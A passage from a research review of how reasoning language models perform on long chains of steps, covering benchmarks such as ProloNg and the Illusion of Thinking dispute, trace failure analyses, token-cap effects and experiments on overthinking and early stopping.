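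As chains grew, the average position of the error settled at 4,000 to 6,000 tokens in the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen and 8,000 to 10,000 in the 32-billion-parameter version. The researchers interpret these ranges as limits on how far each model can reason. But a constant error rate would also give a stable average position in long chains, so the ranges don't show that a model suddenly gets worse at some length.

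Changing the order of the problems gives better evidence that position matters. DeepSeek-R1 and the 32-billion-parameter model did better when the hard problems came first, although the expected accuracy is the same in either order. The smaller model did not improve. Models tended to spend more tokens on the early problems whatever their difficulty, so they may have spent too few on hard problems at the end.

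The researchers also gave the 7-billion-parameter model several unlinked problems in one prompt. It still scored below the expected accuracy, but well above its score on linked problems. Part of the shortfall on linked problems therefore comes from answering several problems at once, and part from the links between them. In more than half of cases, models also never rechecked anything beyond the current problem.

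### What training on chains changed

The researchers then trained R1-Distill-Qwen 7B with reinforcement learning on single problems or on chains.

| Further training | One MATH500 problem | Eight linked, expected | Eight linked, actual | One AIME 2024 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 59% | 11.8% | 48.3% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 70% | 8.4% | 57.9% |
| Chains of two | 95.4% | 69% | 21.4% | 65.4% |
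| Chains of four | 94.6% | 64% | 50.6% | 62.9% |

Training on single problems improved accuracy on them but widened the gap on chains of eight from 47 points to 61. Training on chains of four narrowed it to about 14 points, even though the test chains were twice as long. Much of this model's difficulty therefore came from a lack of suitable training rather than a fixed limit. Chain training also made the model write less per problem and divide its tokens more evenly.

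The comparison isn't perfectly even, because a chained example contains more problems than a single one. The choice of reward also affected the score on eight linked problems. After training on chains of two, the model scored 26.8% when it was rewarded only if both answers were right, and 21.4% when only the last answer counted.

### Long proofs made of small steps

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) introduces ProloNg, a benchmark whose proofs have many small steps, unlike chains of contest problems, which have a few large ones. The model gets a shuffled list of facts and rules and must decide whether a statement follows. For example, Alice may use a payroll system if she is approved for it and has completed her training, approval requires that she is verified, and so on down to the listed facts.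 Each condition has only one rule, so the model doesn't have to choose between alternative rules. The researchers made half of the statements unprovable by altering one necessary fact, so guessing scores 50%.

The depth of a problem is the number of rules on the longest path from the statement down to a fact. All eight models, released between February and April 2026, did very well on shallow problems, but most approached 50% beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with the best model until depth 12 and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and still scored 67% at depth 20. These results are less bleak than those in an earlier version, *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction* (Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim), presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, whose abstract stated that all models fell to chance.

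Depth understates the work, because most rules branch. A typical proof at depth 10 needs 95 rules and 268 facts, and one at depth 20 needs 1,820 rules and 4,855 facts. The researchers did not calculate an expected accuracy, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a model makes an error on each rule or fact with probability *e*, and answers "unprovable" once it has made one. That answer is right for half of the statements, so after *N* rules and facts

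accuracy = ½ + ½(1 − *e*)ᴺ.

The table applies this to the average accuracy of four open models, with *e* set at 1 in 400 to fit the results. The last column comes from a separate test in which every program was about 2,600 tokens long.

| Depth | Rules and facts needed | Accuracy | Calculated, *e* = 1/400 | Accuracy in the longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 99.1% | 99.8% | 85.5% |
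| 2 | 12 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 35 | 97.8% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89 | 89.5% | 90.0% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 189 | 84.3% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 363 | 69.8% | 70.2% | 68.3% |

A constant error rate is enough to explain the fall up to depth 10, although an average over four models can hide a different pattern in each model. By the same formula, GPT-5.5's score at depth 20 corresponds to about one error per 6,200 rules and facts.

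Deeper problems in the original test also had longer programs, so either depth or length could have lowered accuracy. To separate the two, the researchers generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about statements at several depths within each one. Accuracy still fell with depth when length stayed the same. At any given depth, it was also lower than with the original programs, which were mostly shorter. In a statistical analysis, depth and length had effects of similar size.

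But the added lines had nothing to do with the shallow statements, whereas every line in the original programs was necessary. Irrelevant text may be the real problem, as it was for Serval's counter. The models handled hundreds of necessary lines in the original depth-10 programs, so length alone probably doesn't explain why they so often failed to look up a single fact in a program of the same size.

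Beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable", whether or not the statement was provable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements, claiming that the program didn't support conditions that it did support. It correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable ones, but only 11% of those traces identified the missing fact. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements, and its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact for 34 of them. A correct answer on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a correct proof.

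The Qwen3.5 models failed differently, often running out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10. Most other models had a cap of 64,000 tokens, and just copying out a typical depth-22 program would take about 62,000. The cap could therefore have affected the deepest problems, as the researchers acknowledge, but it can't explain most of the failures at depth 10, where a program has only about 2,500 tokens.

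Newer models have since replaced those tested in both benchmarks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested models from autumn 2026 on computer tasks divided into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all six segments in 47% of runs, with an average pass rate of 88% per segment. GLM-5.3-Flash passed all six in 16% of runs, with an average of 74% per segment. Each segment's pass rate counts only the runs that reached it, so the segment rates multiply to the overall rate by definition. They therefore can't show a compositionality gap. Detecting one would require testing each segment separately.

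### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Benchmarks of this kind had already caused a public argument in the summer of 2025. A team at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a distilled Qwen model on four puzzles that get longer as pieces are added:

- **Towers of Hanoi:** *n* disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
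- **Checkers Jumping:** two rows of *n* pieces change sides by sliding and jumping, in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- **Blocks World:** the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Claude almost always solved the Towers of Hanoi with 5 disks (31 moves), but its accuracy had collapsed by 8 disks (255 moves). If "almost always" means 97%, a constant error rate per move would give 78% accuracy with 8 disks.

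Reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then became shorter near the point of collapse, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models a solution method for the Towers of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably carry out a procedure.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), is a short comment written largely by the model Claude Opus. It pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the Apple team had marked models wrong on impossible puzzles. The team dropped those puzzles from a revised version. The main River Crossing result still held, because most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

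Lawsen also blamed the token cap. An early draft assumed that a model had to rewrite the full list of moves at every step, which would use up the cap at 6 to 8 disks, close to where the models failed. Readers objected that models write the list only once. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are then enough for 12 disks. Lawsen corrected the calculation and argued instead that models cut long lists short, citing an output that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

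Some outputs did cut the move list short, but the errors in Apple's data came too early for this to be the main explanation. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks. A model that only shortened its list would not have made an illegal move so early. The Apple team also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks, where the cap could matter.

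Lawsen's last objection was that the test required models to execute every move without tools. When asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate success rates precisely. This shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could follow it for 32,767 moves, since the computer running the program carries out the moves. The Apple team replied that it had excluded tools to test the reasoning itself.

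The experiment with supplied methods was less informative than it seemed. The models could probably already produce the standard method for the Towers of Hanoi. For Checkers Jumping, the supplied method was only to try possible moves and backtrack, so the model still had to search for the solution.

### What later experiments settled

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. The model still struggled at around 8 disks, so the token cap does not fully explain the failures. It also used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too hard. The researchers suggest that the model implicitly recognized that the task was infeasible, but they did not test this.

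They also found that a puzzle with a long solution can be easy. With a boat for four, Gemini reliably solved River Crossing for 100 pairs, which can take about 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. By contrast, *SokoBench* found that planning deteriorated beyond 25 moves in simplified versions of the box-pushing game Sokoban.

Meyerson and colleagues showed that voting on each move is enough to solve a million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé tested whether this also works for Checkers Jumping. They gave models a strategy for choosing each move, banned tools and had the models vote until one move was three votes ahead. The table shows the success rates of GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort.

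| Pieces per side | Moves | Voting on single moves | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, the model never solved the 255-move puzzle but nearly always solved the 288-move one, so length can't have decided the outcome. Most moves had an error rate close to zero, but on a few "hard steps" the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes an error on such a step more likely. If the right move gets 40% of the votes and a single wrong move gets 60%, the right move is first to a three-vote lead only 23% of the time.

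Whenever the model's votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had it predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then combined the predictions. This often corrected the hard steps, which were largely different for each model. A model can therefore fail a longer puzzle because the puzzle happens to include one step that the model consistently gets wrong, even if its accuracy on every other step stays the same.

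## Studies of collected traces: contradictions, lost constraints and failure to stop

A benchmark score can show that a model failed on a long chain of steps, but not whether it forgot a rule, contradicted itself or never stopped checking. To find out, researchers collect traces and label what happens in them, either by hand, with another language model or with a program that counts phrases. They need the full text of each trace, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, many of them small.

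### How DeepSeek-R1 builds a trace

Marjanović and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 400 traces by R1, 100 from each of four kinds of task. They wrote the rules and examples for the labelling and checked the results. R1 typically restated the problem, worked through to a first answer, reconsidered that answer in a series of further cycles, and then settled on a final one. The restatement and the final decision each stayed about the same length across tasks. Most of the difference in length came from the cycles in between.

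Some of these cycles try a new approach, but many return to an old one. In one problem, R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people around a table if three of them want to sit together. It first treated the three as a block and got 720, which is correct. It then fixed one person's seat, got 240, and questioned which of the two conflicting answers was correct. It got 240 again in cycle 13 and 480 in cycle 20.

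The researchers measured this rumination by counting repeated five-word sequences. Repetition increased with problem difficulty. Wrong traces also tended to contain more repetition, but this could be because harder problems lead to both more repetition and more errors.

Their evidence on length is better controlled. They sampled 50 traces for each AIME 2024 problem and sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. The peak came at a different length for each problem, so there was no single token count at which R1 began to fail. Multiplication gave a similar result. R1 was always right with numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong with more than twelve. For sizes in between, accuracy peaked at a medium trace length. A long trace may still be the result of an early wrong turn, which is one explanation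 the researchers suggest. The other is that R1 reaches the right answer and then abandons it.

### Telling right traces from wrong ones

*Know When to Stop* looks for signs of failure other than length. The researchers collected 960 traces by Nemotron-4B, a small open NVIDIA model, 32 for each AIME 2024 problem. They split the traces into five groups by length and compared right and wrong traces within each group.

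| Sign | What the program looks for | Right and wrong traces of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Numbers that appear at least three times near arithmetic signs | 1.5 to 3 times as frequent in wrong traces, except in the longest group |
| Hedging | "wait", "hmm", "not sure" | About 0.5 per 100 words in both |
| Abandonment of an approach | "dead end", "let me try another" | Below 0.08 per 100 words in both |
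| Contradiction | "which is impossible", "can't be right" | Below 0.05 per 100 words in both, with a moderate excess in wrong traces |
| Repetition | Overlap between separate 200-token stretches | Not compared at equal length |

Recomputation best distinguished wrong traces from correct ones. In the group of shortest traces, the program found 14.6 cases of it per 100 words in wrong traces and 4.9 in correct ones. Overall, the average wrong trace contained about four times as many phrases that signal a change of approach, but wrong traces were also much longer. On hard problems, traces that ended within 2,000 tokens were correct 88% of the time, while those of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens were correct 0.6% of the time.

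However, each length group mixes traces from different problems, and a problem with a lot of arithmetic could produce both more repeated numbers and more wrong answers. The count is also crude, because the program treats a 2 that appears in three unrelated equations the same way as a result that the model has worked out three times.

Counting contradiction phrases has a different flaw, because a model that writes "that can't be right" has noticed a problem and may be starting to correct it. The researchers trained one version of the model to stay with right answers and compared it with a version trained by a standard method. The version trained to stay with right answers used more of these phrases on both AIME sets, but its accuracy was 3.1 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 and 2.8 points lower on AIME 2025.

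Counting phrases can't detect a contradiction that the model never notices, so *AbductionBench* has a language model read the whole trace and mark every step that a later step contradicts without acknowledgement. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, link each step to the earlier steps it relies on, then use a logic program to check whether the step follows from them. *ARBOR* (2026) argues for this kind of analysis because counts of phrases and repeated text don't record how one step depends on another.

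### When failing traces are shorter

Sourav and Balwani (2026) found in *The Tell-Tale Trace* that failing traces can also be shorter than successful ones. They used satisfiability puzzles, in which a model must decide whether any choice of true and false values meets every condition on a list. A program tagged each sentence by its role, such as planning, trying values or checking.

In 105 comparisons matched by puzzle and prompt, wrong traces by Llama3-8B averaged about 3,300 characters and correct traces by Qwen3-14B about 7,900. The wrong traces also cycled through the same roles more often, with less variety in what came next. The difference in length may just be because Llama writes less than Qwen. When the researchers compared wrong traces by Llama3-8B with correct traces by the larger Llama3-70B, the wrong ones were longer, at about 3,600 characters against 2,300.

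Cycling and low variety were still associated with failure in the comparison between the two Llama models, but the differences were only 0.01 and 0.03 on measures with values of about 0.6. In the strictest test, which compares right and wrong traces by the same model, the results for cycling and low variety varied from model to model, and only backtracking was consistently more common in wrong traces.

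The apparent conflict with the Nemotron results is mostly due to which traces the researchers counted. Sourav and Balwani set aside traces that looped or hit the cap, which removed the longest failures. The remaining traces were roughly 2,000 tokens or less, so they provide little evidence about coherence over tens of thousands of tokens.

### Forgotten rules and results

Marjanović and colleagues tested whether R1 could remember something from early in its own output. They asked it to state a historical fact of its choice, solve ten AIME problems and then restate the fact. In 15 of 50 trials, R1 never stated a fact at the start. In the other 35, it recalled the fact nearly 85% of the time. In some of the failures, it lapsed into gibberish. R1 could usually retrieve an isolated fact after a long stretch of mathematics, but the test doesn't show whether it would have applied a rule throughout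 that stretch.

Grid puzzles are a better test of this, because every move has to obey the rules. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label the failures in 750 traces by DeepSeek V3.2, 455 of which ended in a wrong answer. To test whether four of these kinds of failure reduce accuracy, they gave the model the opening moves of a correct solution, inserted one kind of failure and let it continue. They used 300 examples each of two puzzles, Bridges (linking numbered islands) and Undead (placing monsters in a grid with mirrors).

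| Failure | Share of failed traces | Change in accuracy, Bridges | Change in accuracy, Undead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same moves from the same position | 33% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Commits early to a wrong arrangement | 32% | −20.8 points | −11.3 points |
| Loses track of the board | 18% | −7.8 points (borderline) | −11.7 points |
| Breaks a rule of the puzzle | 4% | −10.6 points | −11.3 points |

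Broken rules were harmful despite being rare, while the frequent repetition did no measurable harm. The researchers suggest that the model could repair a faulty board by comparing it with the list of moves, but could catch a broken rule only by checking the position against the rules again, because a broken rule left nothing inconsistent in the text.

The result for repetition is weaker because the researchers inserted only two wrong branches, each followed by a return to the right position, while real failed traces averaged at least 35,000 tokens and could contain far more wrong branches. Feng and colleagues found that cutting models' own failed attempts out of their traces raised accuracy. The labels may also understate how often the model broke rules, since GPT-5-mini could give each trace at most three labels, and 76% of failed traces already had one for openly giving up. The model never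 gave up before 22,000 tokens.

Programs can check instructions about format more easily. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, added one to three format rules to each of 420 mathematics problems, such as using no commas or ending with a set phrase. The best of 23 models followed every rule on only 50.7% of the problems. In the three models they examined more closely, compliance fell as traces got longer. Harder problems could both lengthen traces and reduce compliance, so the researchers also lengthened traces artificially. Each time a small distilled Qwen model was about to stop reasoning, they added "Wait" to make it continue. Compliance fell steadily as they raised the number of additions from two to eight.

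They then repeated the rules at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B followed all of them on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The gain in rule-following suggests that the model could still follow the rules. This gain could come from having the rules close to the answer or from reading them twice, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

A change of task can also make a model drop a rule. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) examined 187 cases in which a model did its task correctly but broke a formatting rule that it had followed when it wasn't given the task. In 106 of them, the model followed the rule in one part of the work and dropped it in the next. In another 44, it wrote the required ending in the middle of its response and kept writing. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that many models seem to follow instructions in their answers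 but often break them in their traces.

Reasoning doesn't always make models worse at following rules:

- In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026), researchers asked for peer-reviewed journal articles only. GPT-5.2 broke the constraints in 74.8% of cases without reasoning and 13.2% with it.
- In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), Qwen3-8B worked as an agent with locked files. It violated a lock in 22.8% of relevant commands without reasoning and 1.9% with it.
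- *CCTU* (2026) found mixed effects for GPT-5.1, which with reasoning kept better to limits on particular tools but exceeded the overall limit on tool calls more often.
- *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that reasoning can reduce compliance with simple instructions.

These studies compare reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Fu and colleagues compared shorter traces with longer ones. So reasoning may help a model follow a rule, but the model may still lose track of the rule if it reasons for too long.

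Few studies report error rates by position in the trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that 33.5% of early errors carried through to the answer, compared with 27.4% of those in the middle and 22.5% of late ones, but an early error has more steps left to affect. Among errors with three or four steps left, the rates were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, which shows no steady trend, and the difficulty of the task mattered more than position. These figures measure how often an error at each position affects the answer, not how often models make errors there.

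### How often traces hit the cap

Rates of failure to stop range from almost zero to more than a third, depending on the model, the task and the cap. The table combines mathematics results from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) with programming results from *GVS5H* (2026).

| Task | Model | Token cap | Runs that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (easier contest problems) | Eight models | 32,768 | 0.1% to 0.9% |
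| AIME | Four reasoning models | 32,768 | 6.8% to 11.4% |
| Programming | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | 128,000 | 0% |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 128,000 | 2.2% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 128,000 | 30.0% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 250,000 | 24.8% |

Nearly doubling the cap for Qwen3.8-27B reduced the number of runs cut off by only about a sixth, so most of these runs were not close to finishing. Many of the runs that hit the cap already contained a complete program.

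In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), only 31 of 45,000 responses by three models reached the cap of 65,536 tokens. In 25 of those 31, the last 4,096 tokens consisted of exactly repeated text, and in four of the 25 the repeated text was a single token. The cap therefore cut off little useful reasoning in this test.

Other traces reach the token limit while the model is still checking a correct answer. On the AIME problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, where the smallest OpenThinker3 model also got stuck, Nemotron-4B reached the correct answer of 279 more than once. It kept verifying until it ran out of tokens and never gave a final answer.

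Changes to a trained model can make failure to stop much more common. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studies models after researchers removed some of the network's connections to reduce the computing resources they need. With 60% of the connections removed, about 40% of the traces that never ended already contained the correct answer, typically after about 2,000 tokens. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), Olmo-3-7B exceeded a limit of 32,768 tokens on 39.8% of chemistry questions after further training without reasoning traces.

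A low token cap can also make a model look worse than it is. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reconstructs an earlier study that capped traces at 512 tokens and did not report how many were cut off. In the reconstruction, the cap cut off 45% of traces on MATH-500.

### Questions that have no answer

A model can also fail to stop because the question has no answer. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from 582 grade-school word problems and compared responses to the original and altered versions. A good response to an altered problem would point out that something was missing.

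| Model | Tokens, original question | Tokens, number missing | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (no reasoning) | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |

The two versions differ only in the missing number, so comparing them gives much better evidence of a cause than comparing easy and hard problems. In 95.5% of the traces for the version without the number, R1 expressed doubt that the question could be answered, on average by the second paragraph, but then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant.

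Fan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning does too little to limit response length, and that distillation passes the habit to other models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. The model then wrote longer responses to both complete and incomplete word problems, and pointed out missing information less often. They don't report training it on 50 of R1's responses to ordinary questions instead, which might have had the same effect. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the suspicion about training, as its title indicates.

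R1 can decline to answer in other settings. It did so in 94% of cases when Marjanović and colleagues gave it factual questions with an irrelevant passage. It still wrote about 1,300 tokens on average, compared with about 200 when the passage contained the answer.

Models also persist with puzzles that are too hard for them. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, gave five open models puzzles that required combining three to eight numbers to reach a target. Without a prompt that encouraged them to admit failure, the models almost never did. Between 57% and 68% of the failures, depending on difficulty, were plausible solutions with a hidden mistake, such as using a number twice. In another 30% to 40%, the models kept making new attempts endlessly.

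Exact repetition fell from 13% of failures on the easiest puzzles to 2% on the hardest, although the total number of failures rose. With Qwen3-32B, confident wrong answers used two to three times as many tokens as refusals. A rule that stops hopeless attempts can also stop a slow attempt that would have succeeded. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by setting a maximum rate for such mistakes.

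## Stop-or-continue experiments: do models abandon correct answers?

Stopping a trace early saves tokens. It would also raise accuracy if models often reached a correct answer and then abandoned it. A finished trace doesn't show how often that happens, because a model may be able to give the correct answer well before writing it down. Researchers therefore interrupt traces and make the model answer immediately.

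### Forced answers

At each checkpoint, for example every 512 tokens, the software copies the trace so far, adds the marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Final Answer", and has the model complete the copy. The original trace continues unchanged, so researchers can compare the answers forced at each checkpoint with the final one.

Suppose a trace on the digit problem gives forced answers of 36, 28 and 28 at its first three checkpoints. If the final answer is also 28, everything after the second checkpoint was unnecessary. If the final answer is 7, the extra reasoning did harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) calls these verbose and harmful overthinking, respectively. Harmful overthinking is slightly broader than answer abandonment, because it includes cases where the right answer never appears in the trace but the model would have given it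 if stopped.

### How many tokens come too late to matter

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) described overthinking in early reasoning models mainly as wasted computation. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that in five newer models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens still came after the model had reached its final answer.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each trace about every 256 tokens, had the model answer 16 times from each cut, and used the share of correct answers as the accuracy at that point. They then found each trace's peak, the earliest point with the highest accuracy.

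| Questions | Tokens after the peak | Fall in accuracy from the peak to the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (contest problems) | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME 2024 to 2026 | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

The average share of tokens after the peak depends on how many answers the researchers sample at each cut. It is 74.7% with four answers and 64.3% with 16, because an early cut is more likely to look like the peak by chance when the sample is small. The true share is therefore probably lower still, and closer to the range that Min and colleagues found.

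We can call these tokens wasted only in hindsight. Research surveyed by Hu and colleagues suggests that self-checks within a trace mostly confirm the answer and rarely change it, but nobody can tell in advance which check will catch a mistake. Guan and colleagues matched the accuracy of full traces with only 14.2% of the tokens, but they chose the stopping point for each trace already knowing all the results.

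Stopping rules without access to the right answer can do much worse. In tests by Min and colleagues, Qwen3-30B averaged 81.7% on five benchmarks with full traces. A rule that stopped as soon as consecutive forced answers agreed cut its accuracy to 23.2%, since two matching answers in a row may be the same early mistake. Their own rule waits until new steps start to repeat earlier ones, then checks that the answer is stable and confident. With this rule, the model used 28% fewer tokens and reached 82.5% accuracy.

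### The case that extra reasoning does harm

Some of the evidence that longer reasoning can hurt comes from plots of accuracy against reasoning length. *s1* (2025), an early study of how accuracy changes with the amount of reasoning, found that accuracy gains eventually flattened out. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks "flips", or changes in the answer to an individual problem, and estimates that overthinking starts at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

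*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. Because the tasks were designed to produce this pattern, they show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

Caldarella and colleagues report much larger effects. They forced an answer after every line of a trace and calculated the accuracy a model would have if it always stopped at its first right answer. The table gives their results for two text models.

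| Model and questions | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| Intern-S1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| Intern-S1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The difference between the last two columns is the rate of harmful overthinking, which ranges from 20% to 33% of traces. The AIME figures may come from an unusual sample, since one trace on each of the contest's 30 problems can't produce 58.3%.

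To find out what kinds of errors replace correct answers, the researchers had another model classify 4,842 harmful traces from models that also read images. Most errors were logical errors or misreadings of the image, and calculation errors were never the most common type. In one trace about a food web, the model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared. It later changed its answer to herring, although it explained that herring would increase.

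### The problem with choosing the best moment afterwards

These large gains partly reflect how the researchers chose the stopping point. Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged about 125 lines, each a chance to produce the right answer. GPQA questions have four options, so a model guessing at random each time would pick the right one at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. Real forced answers are not independent guesses, but a trace counts as having "reached" the answer even if only one of them is right by luck.

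Caldarella and colleagues point out that luck should matter most in multiple-choice questions. But in their tests on questions with images, harmful overthinking was more common when the model had to write its own answer (24%) than when it chose from a list (11%). This is a reasonable argument against luck as the explanation, but the two groups contained different questions, and the open-ended ones may have been harder or led to longer traces.

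The 9-point fall measured by Guan and colleagues has a similar weakness. Suppose a trace has 20 cuts and the model's true accuracy is 50% at every one of them. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut will show about 73% on average, so accuracy will seem to fall by about 23 points even though nothing has changed. Guan and colleagues recalculated their result with fewer answers and found an average fall of 11.1 points with four answers per cut, 9.9 with eight, 9.3 with 12 and 9.0 with 16. These figures closely fit the formula

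fall = 7.0 + 8.2 / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of answers per cut. By this estimate, about 7 points would remain even with unlimited answers.

Those 7 points still depend on hindsight. In a hypothetical example, every trace starts with a 50% chance of a right answer. Halfway through, the chance has risen to 75% in half of the traces and dropped to 25% in the others, and the two groups then end up right 75% and 25% of the time. Average accuracy stays at 50%, so continuing does no harm on average. But if researchers pick the moment when each trace's chance is highest, counting the end as 100% or 0%, the average is 78%.

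Guan and colleagues also calculated accuracy with one token cap shared by all 16 traces on a question. This gives a fairer estimate because a lucky stopping point in one trace counts for much less. With the best cap for each question, accuracy was about 76%, compared with 72.3% for full traces. Even this gain of roughly 4 points requires knowing the results in advance.

### Dropping a promising line too soon

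A model can also fail because it leaves a good approach before finishing it. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) calls this underthinking. In the digit problem, a model might count the numbers that begin with 1 and 2, switch to a formula, then switch to a search by last digit, and never complete any of the three, though any one of them would have led to 28.

The study tested DeepSeek-R1 and a preview version of QwQ-32B on mathematics and science questions. Wrong responses were on average more than three times as long as right ones and switched approach about five times as often. Question difficulty may explain both differences, and it is reasonable for a model to keep trying new approaches when it has found none that work.

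Stopping early is harder to justify when a model underthinks, because a trace that jumps between ideas may need more work on one of them. Research cited in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) suggests that models tend to overthink simple problems and underthink hard ones. If so, one token limit for all problems would cut off useful work on the hard ones.

### Commitment and verdict

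A study from November 2026 challenges much of the evidence for harm. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, start from the decision that a stopping rule has to make. At any point *t* in a trace, two probabilities matter. The commitment, *π*ₜ, is the probability that the answer the model would give if stopped now is right. The verdict, *Φ*ₜ, is the probability that its final answer will be right if it continues. The expected gain from stopping is

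*π*ₜ − *Φ*ₜ.

Two traces can each have a 50% chance of ending with a correct answer but differ in whether stopping now would help. If the first trace's current answer has a 75% chance of being correct, stopping gains 25 percentage points. If the second's has a 25% chance, stopping loses 25 points. A program that predicts only whether a trace will end correctly can't distinguish these two cases, however accurate it is.

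Tracking the verdict over time doesn't help either. An accurate prediction of the final result already accounts for any harm that further reasoning will do, so its expected next value equals its current one. The verdict can therefore hold steady while the model is losing a correct answer. The commitment, which is about the current answer, can drift in a predictable direction. The two must be equal at the end of the trace, when the current answer is the final answer, so at any earlier point the verdict minus the commitment is the expected change in commitment over the rest of the trace.

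### How accuracy can fall when no answer changes

Zhou and colleagues also show how accuracy can fall with length because of the survivor effect, in which easy problems drop out of the average first. Here is their example with four traces and lengths of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens.

| Trace | Forced answer at 1,000 tokens | Forced answer at 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Already finished |
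| B | Right | Already finished |
| C | Right | Right |
| D | Wrong | Wrong |

At 1,000 tokens, three of the four running traces have the right answer (75%). At 2,000 tokens, only C and D are still running, and one of them has the right answer (50%). The 25-point drop is entirely a survivor effect, because no trace has changed its answer.

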